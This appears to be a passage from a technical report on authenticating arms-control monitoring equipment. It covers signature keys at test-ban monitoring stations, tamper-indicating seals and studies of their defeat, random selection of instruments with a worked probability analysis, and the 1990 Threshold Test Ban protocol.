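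Once the certificate is in place, the station can sign without anyone present. Waveform stations sign their data frames. Radionuclide stations send their results by e-mail, and *Data Authentication Demonstration for Radionuclide Stations* (1999) showed that they could attach signatures using an ordinary e-mail security standard. The International Data Centre and the national centres fetch the certificates from a shared directory and check the signatures. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014), the International Data Centre does not use data with failed signatures to detect events. A host could therefore keep its station's data out of event detection by invalidating the signatures, though the failures would be visible.

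Stations also receive signed commands, for example to calibrate an instrument or change a key. They need the issuers' certificates to check the signatures, or anyone on the network could order a new key.

Crawford and Chadwick's organisation set a minimum key life of five years. To renew a key, the station would generate a new key pair and countersign the request with the old key. It would keep signing with the old key until the new certificate arrived. Equipment that couldn't store two key pairs would have to switch immediately, leaving its data unverified until the new certificate arrived.

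Countersigning a new key with the old one works only if the old key is still secret. A thief who has copied the old key can also sign a new one, so somebody has to visit the station after a suspected theft.

If a key leaks, the authority adds its certificate to a revocation list. Leaks are hard to detect because signatures made with a copied key look the same as genuine ones. Once someone discovers the leak, all readings signed since the key was last known to be safe are in doubt.

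Stations also need up-to-date lists. Crawford and Chadwick admitted that an official who had lost authority might still command a station that hadn't received the update. They wanted to require more than one official to send the same command, but nobody had implemented this yet. Miljanovic and colleagues later wrote that the network's handling of keys, certificates and revocation lists had known technical faults and often caused trouble during deployment.

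### A token in the host's hands

The people who make the keys today are mostly not from Vienna. CTBTO's *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations*, a course in April 2026, taught nominated station operators to generate key pairs, submit certificate requests and install the certificates. Governments put forward the candidates through their diplomatic missions. The work is divided roughly as follows:

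| Step | Who does it | What a dishonest host operator could try |
|---|---|---|
| Make the key pair | Station operator, using a token | Make it in software and keep a copy |
| Request a certificate | Station operator, through the secretariat's portal | Submit a key that isn't in the station |
| Issue the certificate | Certificate authority | Rely on the authority not checking at the site |
| Sign the data | Token at the station | Give the token false data |
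| Check the signatures | International and national data centres | Spoil signatures so that the centres discard the data |
| Change the key | Station, with the secretariat's authorisation | Repeat any of the tricks used for the first key |
| Revoke the certificate | Certificate authority | Conceal that the key has leaked |

The token signs whatever the equipment sends it, so a host that can open the vault and rewire the input does not need to steal the key.

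The CTBTO's defence against this is partly physical. In Sandia's 2014 description, the equipment is in a locked vault, cabinet or building with an intrusion switch, and the station reports the switch's status to Vienna. Routine maintenance also sets off the switch, so Crawford and Chadwick's organisation compared the alarms with published maintenance plans. This would catch an unplanned visit, but not unauthorised work by a technician during a planned one.

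The secretariat also sends a team to examine each station before accepting it. *Certification of U. S. International Monitoring System Stations*, by Herrington, Rembold and colleagues, describes tests that include cutting the power, removing the GPS signal, sending authenticated commands and changing the key remotely. Stations had often implemented authentication incorrectly, partly because the secretariat had not given operators and manufacturers detailed specifications. In this case Sandia was helping the host prepare, by testing equipment for the US stations and rehearsing the secretariat's visits with them. Its tests are good evidence that the equipment worked, but a suspicious foreign government would want to run its own tests.

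Analysts compare each station's signals with those from the rest of the network and watch for sudden changes in background noise. The comparison with other stations is the network's best protection, because a large explosion shakes seismometers in many countries, and a host that fakes data at its own station to hide one can't change what stations elsewhere record. It helps less with a small explosion that only the nearest stations can detect.

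Crawford and Chadwick similarly thought that their own system's credibility depended on the number of sites, people and governments involved, and that the authentication system could not create trust without them. A neutron detector beside a doorway in a plutonium store has no neighbouring sensors in other countries. If the host copied its key and forged readings, there might be nothing to contradict them, so this kind of sensor has to protect its key much better than one with such neighbours.

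### Sandia's Secure Sensor Protocol

Sandia designed its Secure Sensor Protocol for devices such as electronic seals, door switches, motion detectors and cameras. *CoCIM Data Authentication* (Brotz, 2019) gives three rules for it. The device must sign all data at the source. Every message must include a counter that goes up each time. The electronics must be inside a tamper-indicating enclosure that destroys the private key when it detects entry.

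*Key Management Strategies for Safeguards Authentication and Encryption*, by Coram, Hymel and colleagues, describes one of these devices, a battery-powered seal with a loop of optical fibre. After destroying its keys, the seal switches to a default key. The monitor recognises this key and knows that someone may have tampered with the seal. The host may now have the electronics, but it can't use them to sign as that seal.

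Erasing the key when someone breaks into the enclosure protects it only if the enclosure detects the entry before the intruder reaches the memory. A faulty tamper sensor could also erase the key of an untouched device. The monitor would then have to explain a gap in the authenticated data, and the host might have to accept another inspection.

In the earliest version, staff loaded two shared keys into every seal, one for authentication and one for encryption, and the same keys into the monitor's computer. A site with 1,000 seals would need 2,000 secret keys, all of which would exist outside the seals at some point and could be stolen there. Destroying the seal's copy of a key would not stop someone from using a copy stolen from an office.

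Shared keys had advantages. Their calculations use little power, which matters when a battery has to last several years. They also allow simpler electronics, which are cheaper and easier for an inspector to take apart and search for hidden features.

In the public-key version, the seal generates its own pair of signing keys, and the private key never leaves it. But Coram and colleagues found a flaw in their first design, in which the seal sent its public key over the facility's network when it first connected. The host could intercept that key and substitute its own. It could then alter each later message and sign it again with its own private key, and the forged signature would pass the monitor's check against the substituted public key. Encryption with a shared key made this attack harder, but that key could also be stolen.

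The remedy was a signing authority, a device that stays under the monitor's control. Before the seal goes to the facility, it sends its public key to the signing authority over a secure connection. The authority signs the key and returns the signature. When the seal joins the host's network, it sends the key and signature to the monitor's computer, which checks them using its stored copy of the authority's public key. The host can block this exchange but can't substitute another key. The monitor now has one especially important private key to guard instead of thousands of shared ones.

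A later design also let the seal and the monitor agree on new encryption keys over the network. This is useful when the monitor wants to share data with the operator only after confirming the operator's declarations. The monitor can then change the encryption key and give the operator the old one, so the operator can read the old messages but not the new ones. Unlike the host in Simmons's 1972 scheme, the operator can have the key for checking authenticity from the start.

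Arms control requires a different arrangement, because the host won't accept a device that the monitor prepared alone. *Non-RF Chain of Custody Item Monitor (CoCIM) Development Report* (Brotz, Hymel and colleagues, 2017) describes a seal for containers holding nuclear warheads awaiting dismantlement. The seal has no radio because radio energy near a warhead is a safety concern. The host and monitor set it up together. Only the host handles it for about the next two weeks, opening and closing it about ten times, and then an inspector reads its records.

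The seal creates its keys in hardware when it starts up and puts its public key in an early message. Brotz and colleagues advised the inspector to read this message immediately, before the host takes the seal away, so that the inspector can detect a substitute key later. Setting the clock still requires a computer that belongs to one of the parties, so both sides need confidence that the connecting device can load only the agreed settings.

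These newer seals use ECDSA, an elliptic-curve version of DSA that needs less computation. Sandia built a low-power processor for it, which removed much of the old reason for using shared keys in battery-powered devices but did not make the electronics easier to inspect.

### Replacing the algorithm

A seismic station can stay in service longer than its original cryptography stays secure. CTBTO adopted DSA in 1999, using the hash function SHA-1 and keys of up to 1,024 bits. Researchers later found weaknesses in SHA-1, and 1,024-bit keys no longer gave an adequate safety margin. The secretariat proposed moving gradually to ECDSA. Sandia's slides listed ECDSA in 2014, but Miljanovic and colleagues described engineers deploying and testing it in the standard station software in 2018, at sites in Brazil, Paraguay and Ukraine.

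In 2017 the manufacturer of the network's preferred hardware token announced that it would stop production. CTBTO's engineers added support for a smart card and tested it at a station in Germany. The card cost 56 euros, compared with more than 1,000 for the old token.

The token, the digitiser, the certificate authority and the software at every national centre must all be able to handle a new signature algorithm. The message format can also leave too little room for the new signatures. Crawford and Chadwick's organisation had set aside 40 bytes in each frame for a DSA signature, while post-quantum signatures typically need hundreds or thousands of bytes.

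Post-quantum signatures are designed to withstand large quantum computers, which could work out the private key from the public key in RSA, DSA and ECDSA. A host with that ability could sign as any station using these schemes without touching its token, so the station's enclosure would not detect the forgery. The host could also forge backdated readings, so signed archives would be convincing only if someone had kept a trustworthy copy from before the schemes were broken.

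CTBTO does not appear to have published a plan for moving its stations to post-quantum signatures. Message authentication codes made with shared keys are less vulnerable to quantum attack. Mukhortova and Afonin, in *Methodology For Monitoring the Correctness Of the Transmission Of Data*, compared codes and signatures for inspectors' tablets and classed the codes as resistant to quantum attack. They suggested codes for large volumes of routine data and signatures for critical evidence. For a station that many governments want to check, the codes still have the drawback that led Sandia to public keys in 1996.

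The matter became more urgent in December 2026, when the NSA (2026) told owners, operators and suppliers of US national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. A few days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies wrote that there was no immediate threat to the public and that the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, were unaffected. They plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years early.

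The companies are withholding their methods and did not name the affected algorithms, give key sizes or explain how much computing an attack would take. Their statement is therefore not enough to determine whether a host could forge the ECDSA signatures of a test ban station.

Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, reports that Filippo Valsorda, whose judgement he trusts, took the algorithms listed in the NSA's advice as a sign that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Hurst was less sure, because the NSA had already specified larger curves in earlier guidance. Both readings seem possible, and a treaty body choosing equipment now would be unwise to rely on the reassuring one.

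A station that moves to a post-quantum signature scheme may later have to change schemes again. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack, found with an AI model, that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. No production system was affected, but a station built around HAWK would already need a different scheme. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) treats the ability to change algorithms as the real measure of readiness.

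The ability to replace a signature algorithm is awkward to build into a sealed treaty sensor. Any way of installing new signing software could also be used for tampering, and the host will want to examine the new code before it runs. Signing every reading with two schemes based on different mathematics would give the parties more time to replace a broken scheme, since a forger would have to break both, but it would use more power and make the messages longer. If the sensor checks updates with its old signature algorithm, the parties have to replace that algorithm before anyone breaks it. Otherwise, the host could sign its own update.

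## Tamper-indicating enclosures and seals

A signature protects a reading only after it is signed, so the sensor, the raw-signal cable, the digitiser and the stored key all need to be physically enclosed.

Leaving part of this boundary out of the original design is expensive. Tolk and colleagues reported that the plant that had to retrofit several hundred metres of conduit paid much more than it would have during construction. They also called for an inspection plan that covered every tamper-indicating surface and included random checks. The host has to provide an escort for every inspection, and workers may have to put up scaffolding to reach some surfaces.

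Signing data close to the sensor saves inspectors a lot of work because it leaves them less surface to check for tampering. A conduit 300 metres long and 5 centimetres across has an outer surface of about 47 square metres. If the sensor and a digitiser that signs its own data fit into a 20-centimetre cube, the surface is about a quarter of a square metre. However, a site with many sensors may need many signing devices, each with a key that somebody has to manage.

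Equipment also needs protection when it isn't running. Tolk and colleagues wanted it sealed during shipping, installation and storage, whenever an unauthorised person might reach it. They did not think a locked cabinet was enough by itself.

### Locks, seals and alarms

Unlike a lock or a seal, an alarm reports an entry as it happens. Johnston and Garcia (2002) complained in *Analyzing Vulnerability Results for Tags and Tamper-Indicating Seals* that even security professionals often confuse locks with seals.

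A lock is of little use to a monitor, since the host owns the building and has unlimited time. Johnston and Warner (2010) pointed out in *Better Approaches to Physical Tamper Detection* that nobody needs a real-time alarm if they can't respond immediately. The monitor's staff may be on another continent, and the guards at the site work for the host. The equipment itself therefore has to make any immediate response, usually by erasing its keys.

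That leaves seals and enclosures as the monitor's main physical protection. A seal on a cabinet door does not reveal a cut through the back of the cabinet. The IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011) therefore treats the container, the wire or other fastening, and the seal as a single sealing system, and inspectors have to examine all three.

### Comparing a surface with its record

Passive seals need no power. The best known is a coin-sized copper and brass cap that the IAEA has used since the 1960s. An inspector threads a wire through the closure and snaps the cap shut over its ends. A host could make a similar cap, so each one has random scratches and smears of solder on the inside, and the agency keeps an image of these marks. An inspector later removes the seal and takes it to Vienna, where staff compare the marks with the image. In 2011 they were checking about 20,000 caps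 a year.

This work is slow, and the result arrives after the inspector has left the site. Inspectors can check some other passive seals on site. One has a loop of many plastic fibres, whose ends form a random pattern when the inspector closes the seal. The inspector shines a light through the fibres, photographs the pattern, and compares it with a new photograph on a later visit. For underwater containers, the agency has bolts with randomly arranged metal discs inside. An ultrasonic reader checks the echoes from the discs against a stored pattern, and a part inside the bolt breaks if someone tries to remove the bolt.

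Enclosures can use the same principle over a larger area. *Tamper-Indicating Enclosures, A Current Survey* (Smartt and Gastelum, 2015) describes camera housings made of anodised aluminium, which has a thin oxide layer that reveals bare metal when cut. The IAEA also powder-coats its equipment cabinets, which makes repairs easier to see.

The monitor may not be allowed to paint a container that belongs to the host, but it can record the container's existing surface. The IAEA's laser mapping system measures the cracks, pits and dents on part of a container and compares them with an earlier scan to detect whether anyone has cut and rewelded the wall. Inspectors used the system on spent fuel casks in Canada in 2024, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

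### Seals that monitor themselves

A passive seal can stay broken for a long time before anyone looks at it. *Cybersecurity for Safeguards*, by Haddal, DeLand and colleagues, gives 90 days as the typical period between inspectors' visits to unattended systems. Active seals and enclosures use power to check themselves between visits.

The IAEA's electronic optical seal sends a pulse of laser light around a fibre loop about eight times a second. If somebody opens the loop, the seal records the date, the time and how long the loop stayed open. The agency wrote in 2011 that it knew of no way to splice the fibre between pulses.

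The seal's electronics need their own enclosure. A foil of very fine wires lines the housing to detect drilling, and small switches detect opening. In either case, the seal erases its keys. Its main batteries last two years, but an emergency battery with a life of about ten years reserves enough power to erase the keys. Without it, a host could wait for the main batteries to run down before opening the housing.

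Smartt and Gastelum listed larger versions, such as a conductive fabric that wraps a whole container and whose electrical resistance changes if something pierces it. A light sensor can detect light inside a box that should always be dark. But an intruder can make the box dark again, so the sensor has to keep an authenticated record of when light came in.

With several active layers, Tolk and colleagues thought, inspectors might not need to examine passive surfaces at all unless something unusual had happened. This would spare the host many escorted visits. The monitor would depend more on electronics, though, and a false alarm from an active enclosure can be more disruptive than a scratch on a cabinet:

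| Protection | Who checks it, and when | A possible false alarm | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal cap seal | IAEA staff in Vienna, after removal | Damage during plant work | Measuring the sealed material again |
| Fibre-bundle seal | Inspector, during a visit | A damaged fibre | A new seal, and perhaps a new measurement |
| Electronic loop seal | The seal, about eight times a second; inspectors read its log on site or remotely | A worker opens the loop by mistake | Explaining the recorded opening, and perhaps a new measurement |
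| Foil or mesh around electronics | The device itself, continuously | A faulty switch or broken wire | Lost keys, a replacement device and a gap in authenticated data |
| Painted cabinet or conduit | Inspector with an escort, partly at random | A scratch from a trolley or ladder | Closer examination, and doubt about the data that passed through |

### Defeating 244 seals

The best-known evidence against seals comes from Roger Johnston's Vulnerability Assessment Team, first at Los Alamos National Laboratory and later at Argonne. The team looked for ways to defeat a seal, which means opening it and then closing or replacing it without the inspector noticing. Tearing a seal off doesn't count, because the inspector will see that it is missing.

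*Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals*, an early Los Alamos study, covered 79 designs and reported ways to defeat all of them. By 2006 the team had studied 244 designs in detail, including government and commercial seals, both mechanical and electronic. The most expensive cost 10,000 times as much as the cheapest. Johnston (2006), in *New Research on Tamper-Indicting Seals*, reported that one well-practised person could defeat all 244 with simple tools.

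The fastest attack on each seal took a median of 43 seconds and cost a median of $5 in tools and supplies. The means were higher, at 1.4 minutes and $78. Thinking of the attack took a median of 12 minutes, although learning to do it well often took much longer. Price was a poor guide to security, since each extra dollar spent on a seal added only about 0.3 seconds to the time it took to defeat.

Many of the 244 seals were not intended for treaty use, but Johnston and Warner stated that 19% of them, or about 46 designs, had some role in nuclear safeguards. Johnston, Warner and colleagues (2005), in *Nuclear safeguards and security*, had already counted at least 20 defeated seals in nuclear use somewhere in the world.

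The evidence that the attacks worked is uneven. The team developed 393 attacks on the 244 seals but tested only 7% of the attacks in rigorous blind trials with the people who used or inspected the seals. For another 7%, these people examined the attacked seals in less formal tests and found no tampering. Users agreed that a further 22% would work after watching a demonstration, and that 30% would work after a briefing. The team judged the remaining 34% from its own experience, because it had no user or application to test against.

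Some of the missing tests were beyond the team's control. Johnston and Garcia wrote that sponsors were rarely willing to pay for blind trials. When trials did take place, security managers often sent their best inspectors, who also knew that they were looking for tampering. These conditions would tend to make the seals look better than they are in ordinary use. In one trial with tamper-evident packaging, 71 specialists did no better than random guessing at detecting tampering that a college student had done by simple means. Consumer packaging is very different from a treaty seal, but the result gives some reason to doubt that inspectors can reliably detect tampering by eye alone.

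The 43-second attack time matters less for a treaty than for preventing theft. A thief has to finish before a guard comes back, but a host can take a week, so the monitor needs to know whether an inspector would find traces afterwards. An earlier count by the team, covering 289 successful attacks on 198 designs, is more useful here because the team graded attacks by the inspection they could survive. Attacks in the lowest grade fooled only the normal inspection. Those in higher grades survived a careful look at the outside and, higher still, a careful look at the opened seal. The team placed about 15% in the top grade, meaning it knew of no technology that would reveal the attack. A more thorough inspection should therefore have found traces of most of the others.

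Johnston's remedies also concerned inspection more than hardware. He thought 60% of the attacks had simple, cheap countermeasures, most of them changes in how people install and check the seal. Another 27% had feasible countermeasures that were harder or more expensive. He wanted inspectors to practise on samples of attacked seals so they would know what to look for. Johnston and Garcia found that managers often worried when they saw a seal defeated, relaxed when they heard there was an easy fix, and then never made it.

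### How the IAEA and seal designers have responded

White, Parada and colleagues (2024) stated in *Puck Passive Loop Seal*, a paper from Sandia, that commercial loop seals do not meet the IAEA's requirements. The agency wants proof that a seal is not a counterfeit, and it wants the seal to show whether anyone has removed and replaced the wire. An independent body assesses every sealing system for weaknesses before the agency authorises it. Haddal and colleagues explained that member states help develop the equipment through support programmes, and that a programme other than the developer's carries out the review. They advised repeating the review after any modification.

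This is a reasonable reply to results about cheap cargo seals, but it is less convincing for the seals in Johnston's study that already had a role in safeguards. His published totals don't separate out those seals, so the totals can't show how well any particular IAEA seal would perform.

Johnston also argued that ordinary seals have a basic design fault: they must preserve evidence of opening until an inspector arrives, which gives an intruder time to hide the evidence or fit a fresh copy. He proposed "anti-evidence" seals, which hold a secret from the start and erase it when opened. An inspector who finds the correct secret knows the seal has stayed closed. An intruder gains nothing by copying the hardware, because the copy will not contain the secret.

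One of the team's prototypes, made from less than $8 of parts, shows the time of opening and a code for that minute, then erases all later codes. A host that opens the container in March and closes it again can't make the seal show the right code when the inspector comes in June.

The IAEA's electronic seal works on much the same principle when it erases its keys, as do the Sandia seals that destroy their private keys. Johnston was recommending his own team's inventions, but he and Warner acknowledged that the batteries run down, someone has to protect the secrets, the sensors can miss an intruder, and the false alarm rate was still unknown. They also wrote that nobody was interested in better seals.

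That last complaint is now dated, although change has been slow. The agency published about 40 requirements for a new passive seal in 2020. In *The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards Use*, Enders, Baird and colleagues (2021) described how hard it was to replace a design so established in the agency's work while balancing cost, security and ease of use. The agency first presented details of the replacement in 2022. Inspectors can check the new seal on site with a handheld reader. In mid-2025 the agency was still gradually replacing the metal cap.

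By then, a newer electronic seal, the Active Universal Asymmetric Seal, had started to replace the optical one and was in use at eight facilities in four states. The agency had also installed laser curtains at five facilities. These detect anyone entering a storage area, so inspectors don't have to seal each cask separately.

Replacing designs slowly is a security problem. White and colleagues warned that the longer a design stays in service, the longer an adversary can exploit any weakness it finds. An adversary that found a way to defeat the metal cap seal in 1980 could have used it for more than forty years. But each new design has to pass reviews and field tests, and Haddal and colleagues wrote that authorisation can take several years.

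### When the host's staff apply the seal

Better hardware helps less if inspectors never handle it. Johnston, Warner and colleagues noted that treaty inspectors may not be allowed to handle containers or weapons, and may have to watch while the host's staff fit and remove the seals. Few seals at the time were designed to guard against a dishonest installer.

The IAEA sometimes lets operators apply seals because it doesn't have enough inspectors. *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators* (2017) gives the example of Sweden's planned repository for spent fuel, where transport casks will need sealing and unsealing about once a day for decades. Sending an inspector every time would heavily burden the agency.

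In 2011 the agency agreed to let the operator's staff attach its electronic optical seal, provided that an inspector verified the seal before anyone detached it. This is safer than letting them attach a metal cap seal, because the electronic seal logs when the loop closed and whether it opened again. The log can't show what was in the container when the operator closed it, so the monitor needs a camera, a measurement or a person in the room to establish that.

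### What a broken seal proves

A broken seal doesn't by itself show who broke it, whether they meant to, or whether they touched anything behind it. Smartt and Gastelum noted that ordinary work in a nuclear plant can scratch or break an enclosure.

The more readily inspectors treat scratches as evidence of an attack, the fewer attacks they will miss and the more false accusations they will make. Johnston and Garcia thought the two errors were about equally bad for most uses. They made an exception for cheap goods that the owner can throw away when in doubt, but this doesn't apply to a canister of plutonium, which can't be discarded that way.

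Large numbers of seals make the problem worse. Suppose inspectors check 20,000 seals a year and one in 1,000 looks suspicious because of ordinary wear. They will find 20 suspicious seals even if every host is honest. If one host has broken into a container and the inspectors detect it, 20 of the 21 suspicious seals will be the result of wear.

White and colleagues had false alarms with the Puck, an experimental seal full of coloured beads that turn black in air. Of the 83 seals they built for testing, one turned black without any tampering, and four more turned black when the team inserted the wires. An inspector would notice those failures immediately and use another seal. Ageing was a more serious problem, because every version with openings for a wire darkened over time. After three or four months at room temperature, some were dark enough for an inspector to suspect tampering. The IAEA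 had asked for a seal that could last up to three years in much harsher temperatures.

The agency can tolerate seals that break for unclear reasons because its main check is accounting for the nuclear material, and seals only preserve the results of earlier measurements. After a seal breaks, inspectors can measure the material again. This causes the host some disruption, but if the amount is correct, nobody has to decide whether a worker broke the seal by accident.

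Spent fuel in a closed storage cask is difficult to measure again, and the agency has recently approved a dual system of containment and surveillance for a dry storage site in Brazil. With two systems, damage to one seal does not necessarily interrupt the whole record. In warhead monitoring, repeating a measurement means bringing back the information barrier and going through the host's security procedures again. A false alarm there would burden both sides much more, and the host could reasonably object if false alarms were frequent.

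A broken seal on an instrument is a different problem because the monitor can't repeat the old readings. If an inspector finds an opened camera housing in June and last checked it in March, three months of pictures are in doubt, even if every signature is valid. Tolk and colleagues required each system to have a recovery plan with agreed steps for re-establishing its authenticity after a suspected breach. Such a plan can make the camera trustworthy from June onwards, but to trust any of the earlier pictures, the monitor needs evidence of when the housing was opened. An active enclosure with an authenticated log can supply this evidence, and the host can compare the recorded time with its maintenance records.

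## Joint development and random selection of equipment

A seal can only preserve an instrument as it was when it was sealed. If the host had already built in a hidden switch, the switch will still be there when the seal is found intact. The monitor therefore needs to know what was inside the enclosure when it was sealed, which again raises the question of which side examines the equipment last.

### Who supplies the instrument

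Under Brotz's rule, the supplier is whoever last had sole control of the equipment, and the other side then has to search it for hidden functions. For measurements on warheads, the host will almost certainly be the supplier. Luke (2010), in *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design*, assumed this even for equipment the two sides develop together. Anything that enters a nuclear weapons plant has to meet the host's rules on safety, health, the environment and security, which are unrelated to the treaty and which the host can't waive for a visitor's detector.

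Commercial equipment seems to solve the problem, because a company that sells detectors to laboratories around the world has no stake in the treaty. Tolk recommended "blind buys", in which the buyer stays anonymous so that an adversary can't tamper with the order. He wanted these to include compilers, which turn source code into machine code. He also advised buying enough processors and memory chips to last the whole inspection regime, preferably from a single production lot so that they would be easier to inspect.

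Between 2005 and 2008, a US team built a plutonium-measuring system from commercial parts. White (2012) reports in *Review of Prior U.S. Attribute Measurement Systems* that it ran on a version of Windows XP and started from a CD holding about 400 megabytes. A small program operated the commercial analysis software by imitating a keyboard and mouse. In an earlier purpose-built system, each computer ran from a software image about the size of a floppy disk, less than one two-hundredth as large. White concluded that commercial parts made the system easier to build but harder to authenticate, because general-purpose products do many things the treaty doesn't need and their makers rarely publish the designs. It is hard to see how anyone could show that a copy of Windows does only what the parties agreed.

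Joint development starts earlier, with the two sides writing the requirements and designing the instrument together. Brotz's inspection method shows why this helps. Inspectors compare the circuit diagram with the requirements, then the board layout with the approved diagram, then the finished board with the approved layout. If one side builds the whole system alone, the other has to compare a finished machine with a list of requirements, which is harder and leaves more doubt.

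MacArthur (2011), in *Joint Development*, drew on experience with a Russian-built system called AVNG. He found that collaboration worked well in the design phase, which is mostly discussion and paper, but that true collaboration on building the equipment was difficult, expensive and slow, with "lots and lots of travel". His main reservation was that joint development can show whether a system could work, but not whether it is working. A monitor that knows a design thoroughly may trust a particular machine without good reason, since the host could have changed it after the last joint meeting.

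### A six-step procedure

MacArthur and colleagues combined joint development with random selection in 2012:

1. The two sides design the instrument together and share as much of the building and testing as they can. Each keeps an identical reference copy.
2. The host examines several further copies and certifies them.
3. The monitor randomly picks one certified copy for use and at least one to take home. Both sides seal the remaining copies as spares.
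4. The monitor examines its copies in its own laboratory.
5. The two sides test the chosen instrument together at the host's site.
6. They use it for the inspection.

The host is still the last party to examine in private the instrument that will measure its warhead. The monitor can never take that instrument apart, but it can take apart others that the host prepared without knowing which ones the monitor would choose.

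An earlier paper by MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues (2010), *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool*, stressed that random selection doesn't authenticate anything by itself. Selection moves the examination from a short, closely watched visit in the host's building to the monitor's own laboratory, where staff have time to reverse-engineer the hardware and software completely. Even simply checking whether the selected copy matches the agreed drawings could be very useful.

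Everything then depends on the copies staying the same after the choice, so the two sides have to keep three separate chains of custody:

| Who keeps custody | Of which copy | From and until | What could go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | The one for use | Certification until the inspection | Somebody adds a transmitter after the host's checks |
| Monitor | The one for use | The choice until the inspection | The host replaces it with a rigged copy |
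| Monitor | The ones for examination | The choice until they reach the monitor's laboratory | The host replaces a rigged copy with a clean one |

After the monitor chooses an instrument for use, neither side can be left alone with it, so both must seal it or watch it. This is harder for the monitor because the equipment is in the host's building. A host that can defeat the monitor's seals can let the monitor choose freely and then swap the instrument overnight.

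Tolk pointed out that the monitor can't select an instrument for examination after the instrument has measured a secret object, because it might still contain secret data. The monitor therefore can't take home an instrument that has been used this way, although that would be the most direct way to find out whether its data were genuine.

Large instruments make the procedure costly. MacArthur and colleagues suggested building them from modules and selecting individual modules instead of whole instruments. They described a neutron detector made of six polyethylene slabs, each of which would be much easier to ship than the whole detector. The modules shouldn't be too small, though, because people can lose track of small items during selection.

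The joint test in step 5 is weaker than it sounds. Testers would normally use a source that has not been disclosed to the instrument's designer or identified to the instrument in advance. Here the suitable sources contain kilograms of plutonium and are in the host's building, and MacArthur and colleagues found it difficult to conceive of a way to put one into the instrument without the host knowing which it was. A device that produces artificial detector pulses could test everything except the detectors. In 2012 nobody had examined either option in detail, and MacArthur and colleagues acknowledged that people often invoked random selection without a good understanding of how it would work in practice.

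### The odds for a host that cheats

Suppose the host presents n copies and has altered t of them. The monitor uses one and examines k others. The host succeeds if the monitor uses an altered copy and all the copies it examines are sound. The probability is

(t/n) × C(n−t, k) / C(n−1, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The first factor is the chance that the monitor picks an altered copy for use. That leaves n−1 copies, of which n−t are sound, and the second factor is the chance that all k examined copies come from the sound ones.

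With ten copies, two of them altered and three examined, the first factor is 2/10. Nine copies remain, eight of them sound. There are 56 ways to choose three from eight and 84 ways to choose three from nine, so the host's chance is 0.2 × 56/84, or about 13%. Other numbers of altered copies give the following results:

| Altered copies out of ten | Host succeeds unseen | Monitor finds an altered copy | Neither |
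|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 30.0% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 13.3% | 53.3% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 70.8% | 16.7% |
| 4 | 9.5% | 83.3% | 7.1% |
| 5 | 6.0% | 91.7% | 2.4% |

Altering two copies gives the host its best chance of success in a single batch, 13%, but it is four times as likely to be caught as to succeed. A host that cares about getting caught might prefer to alter only one. Most of the time it will neither succeed nor get caught, and it can try again with the next batch. If it keeps altering one copy per batch until it either succeeds or gets caught, its overall chance of success is 25%.

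Once the monitor examines five of the ten copies, examining more does not reduce the host's chance of success on a single occasion. The host's best choice is then to alter one copy, which gives it a 10% chance. Reducing this to 5% requires 20 copies. Extra examinations do help against a host that tries repeatedly. If the monitor examines all nine unused copies each time, the host's chance of eventually succeeding falls from one in four to one in ten.

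A host that needs an altered instrument at every inspection has much worse odds. If the monitor chooses from a new batch each time, and each batch contains two altered copies, the host's chance of succeeding at five inspections in a row is about 1 in 24,000.

All these figures depend on the monitor recognising every altered copy it examines. If its laboratory has only an even chance of noticing the alteration in each altered copy, the host should alter five of the ten, which raises its chance of success to about 23%. Even this probably understates the host's chance, because the host would make the same alteration in every copy it alters, and a laboratory that misses it once is likely to miss it every time. If there is an even chance that the laboratory's methods can't reveal this kind of alteration at all, the host should alter all ten copies, and it will succeed half the time, however many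 copies the monitor dismantles. A monitor in this position should spend its money on better examination before it buys more copies.

The formula also assumes that the host can't predict or influence the choice and that nobody changes a copy afterwards. It covers only differences between the copies and the agreed design. If one side hid a weakness in the design itself, every copy will have it and still match the drawings, so the monitor has to find such a weakness during joint development.

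### The 1990 test ban protocol

The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on a detailed procedure with paired equipment two decades earlier, but in that procedure the selection protected the host. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974), usually called the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. It entered into force in December 1990 with a long protocol that let each side measure the other's larger tests on site.

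For one of the two methods, the host drilled a second hole about 11 metres from the one containing the bomb. The monitor lowered its own cables into this hole. When the bomb exploded, the cables would record the shock wave's position over time, and the monitor could use this to calculate the yield.

Cables so close to a nuclear explosion might also pick up signals that revealed something about the weapon. The protocol therefore required an "anti-intrusiveness device" in every cable between the hole and the monitor's recorders, to interrupt any signal unrelated to the yield measurement. The host supplied devices of models that both sides had approved, and the monitor's staff installed them while the host's staff watched. Until the final rehearsal, both sides could test the devices, but neither could touch them unless the other was watching.

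When everyone left the area before the explosion, the host took sole control of triggering the devices. In principle, it could also have used them to block the yield data. The protocol prohibited this and required the host to install equipment in the monitor's recording room to track the length of the interruption, so misuse would probably have left evidence.

Both sides sealed the recording rooms whenever the monitor's staff were away. Two of the host's staff could join the monitor's staff there for the last two hours before everyone withdrew, and they all had to leave together. The monitor then watched the area on closed-circuit television. After the explosion, the two teams went back in together, and the monitor's staff recovered the recordings and made two identical copies. The host picked one, and the remaining copy was the only data from the test that the monitor kept. If the monitor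 had tried to hide something extra on one copy, the host would have had an even chance of picking that copy.

Section VIII of the protocol gave the host three chances to examine the equipment. The first was a "familiarization", for which the monitor delivered a full set of equipment with circuit diagrams and instructions. The host had 45 days to approve each item or explain in writing what was wrong with it.

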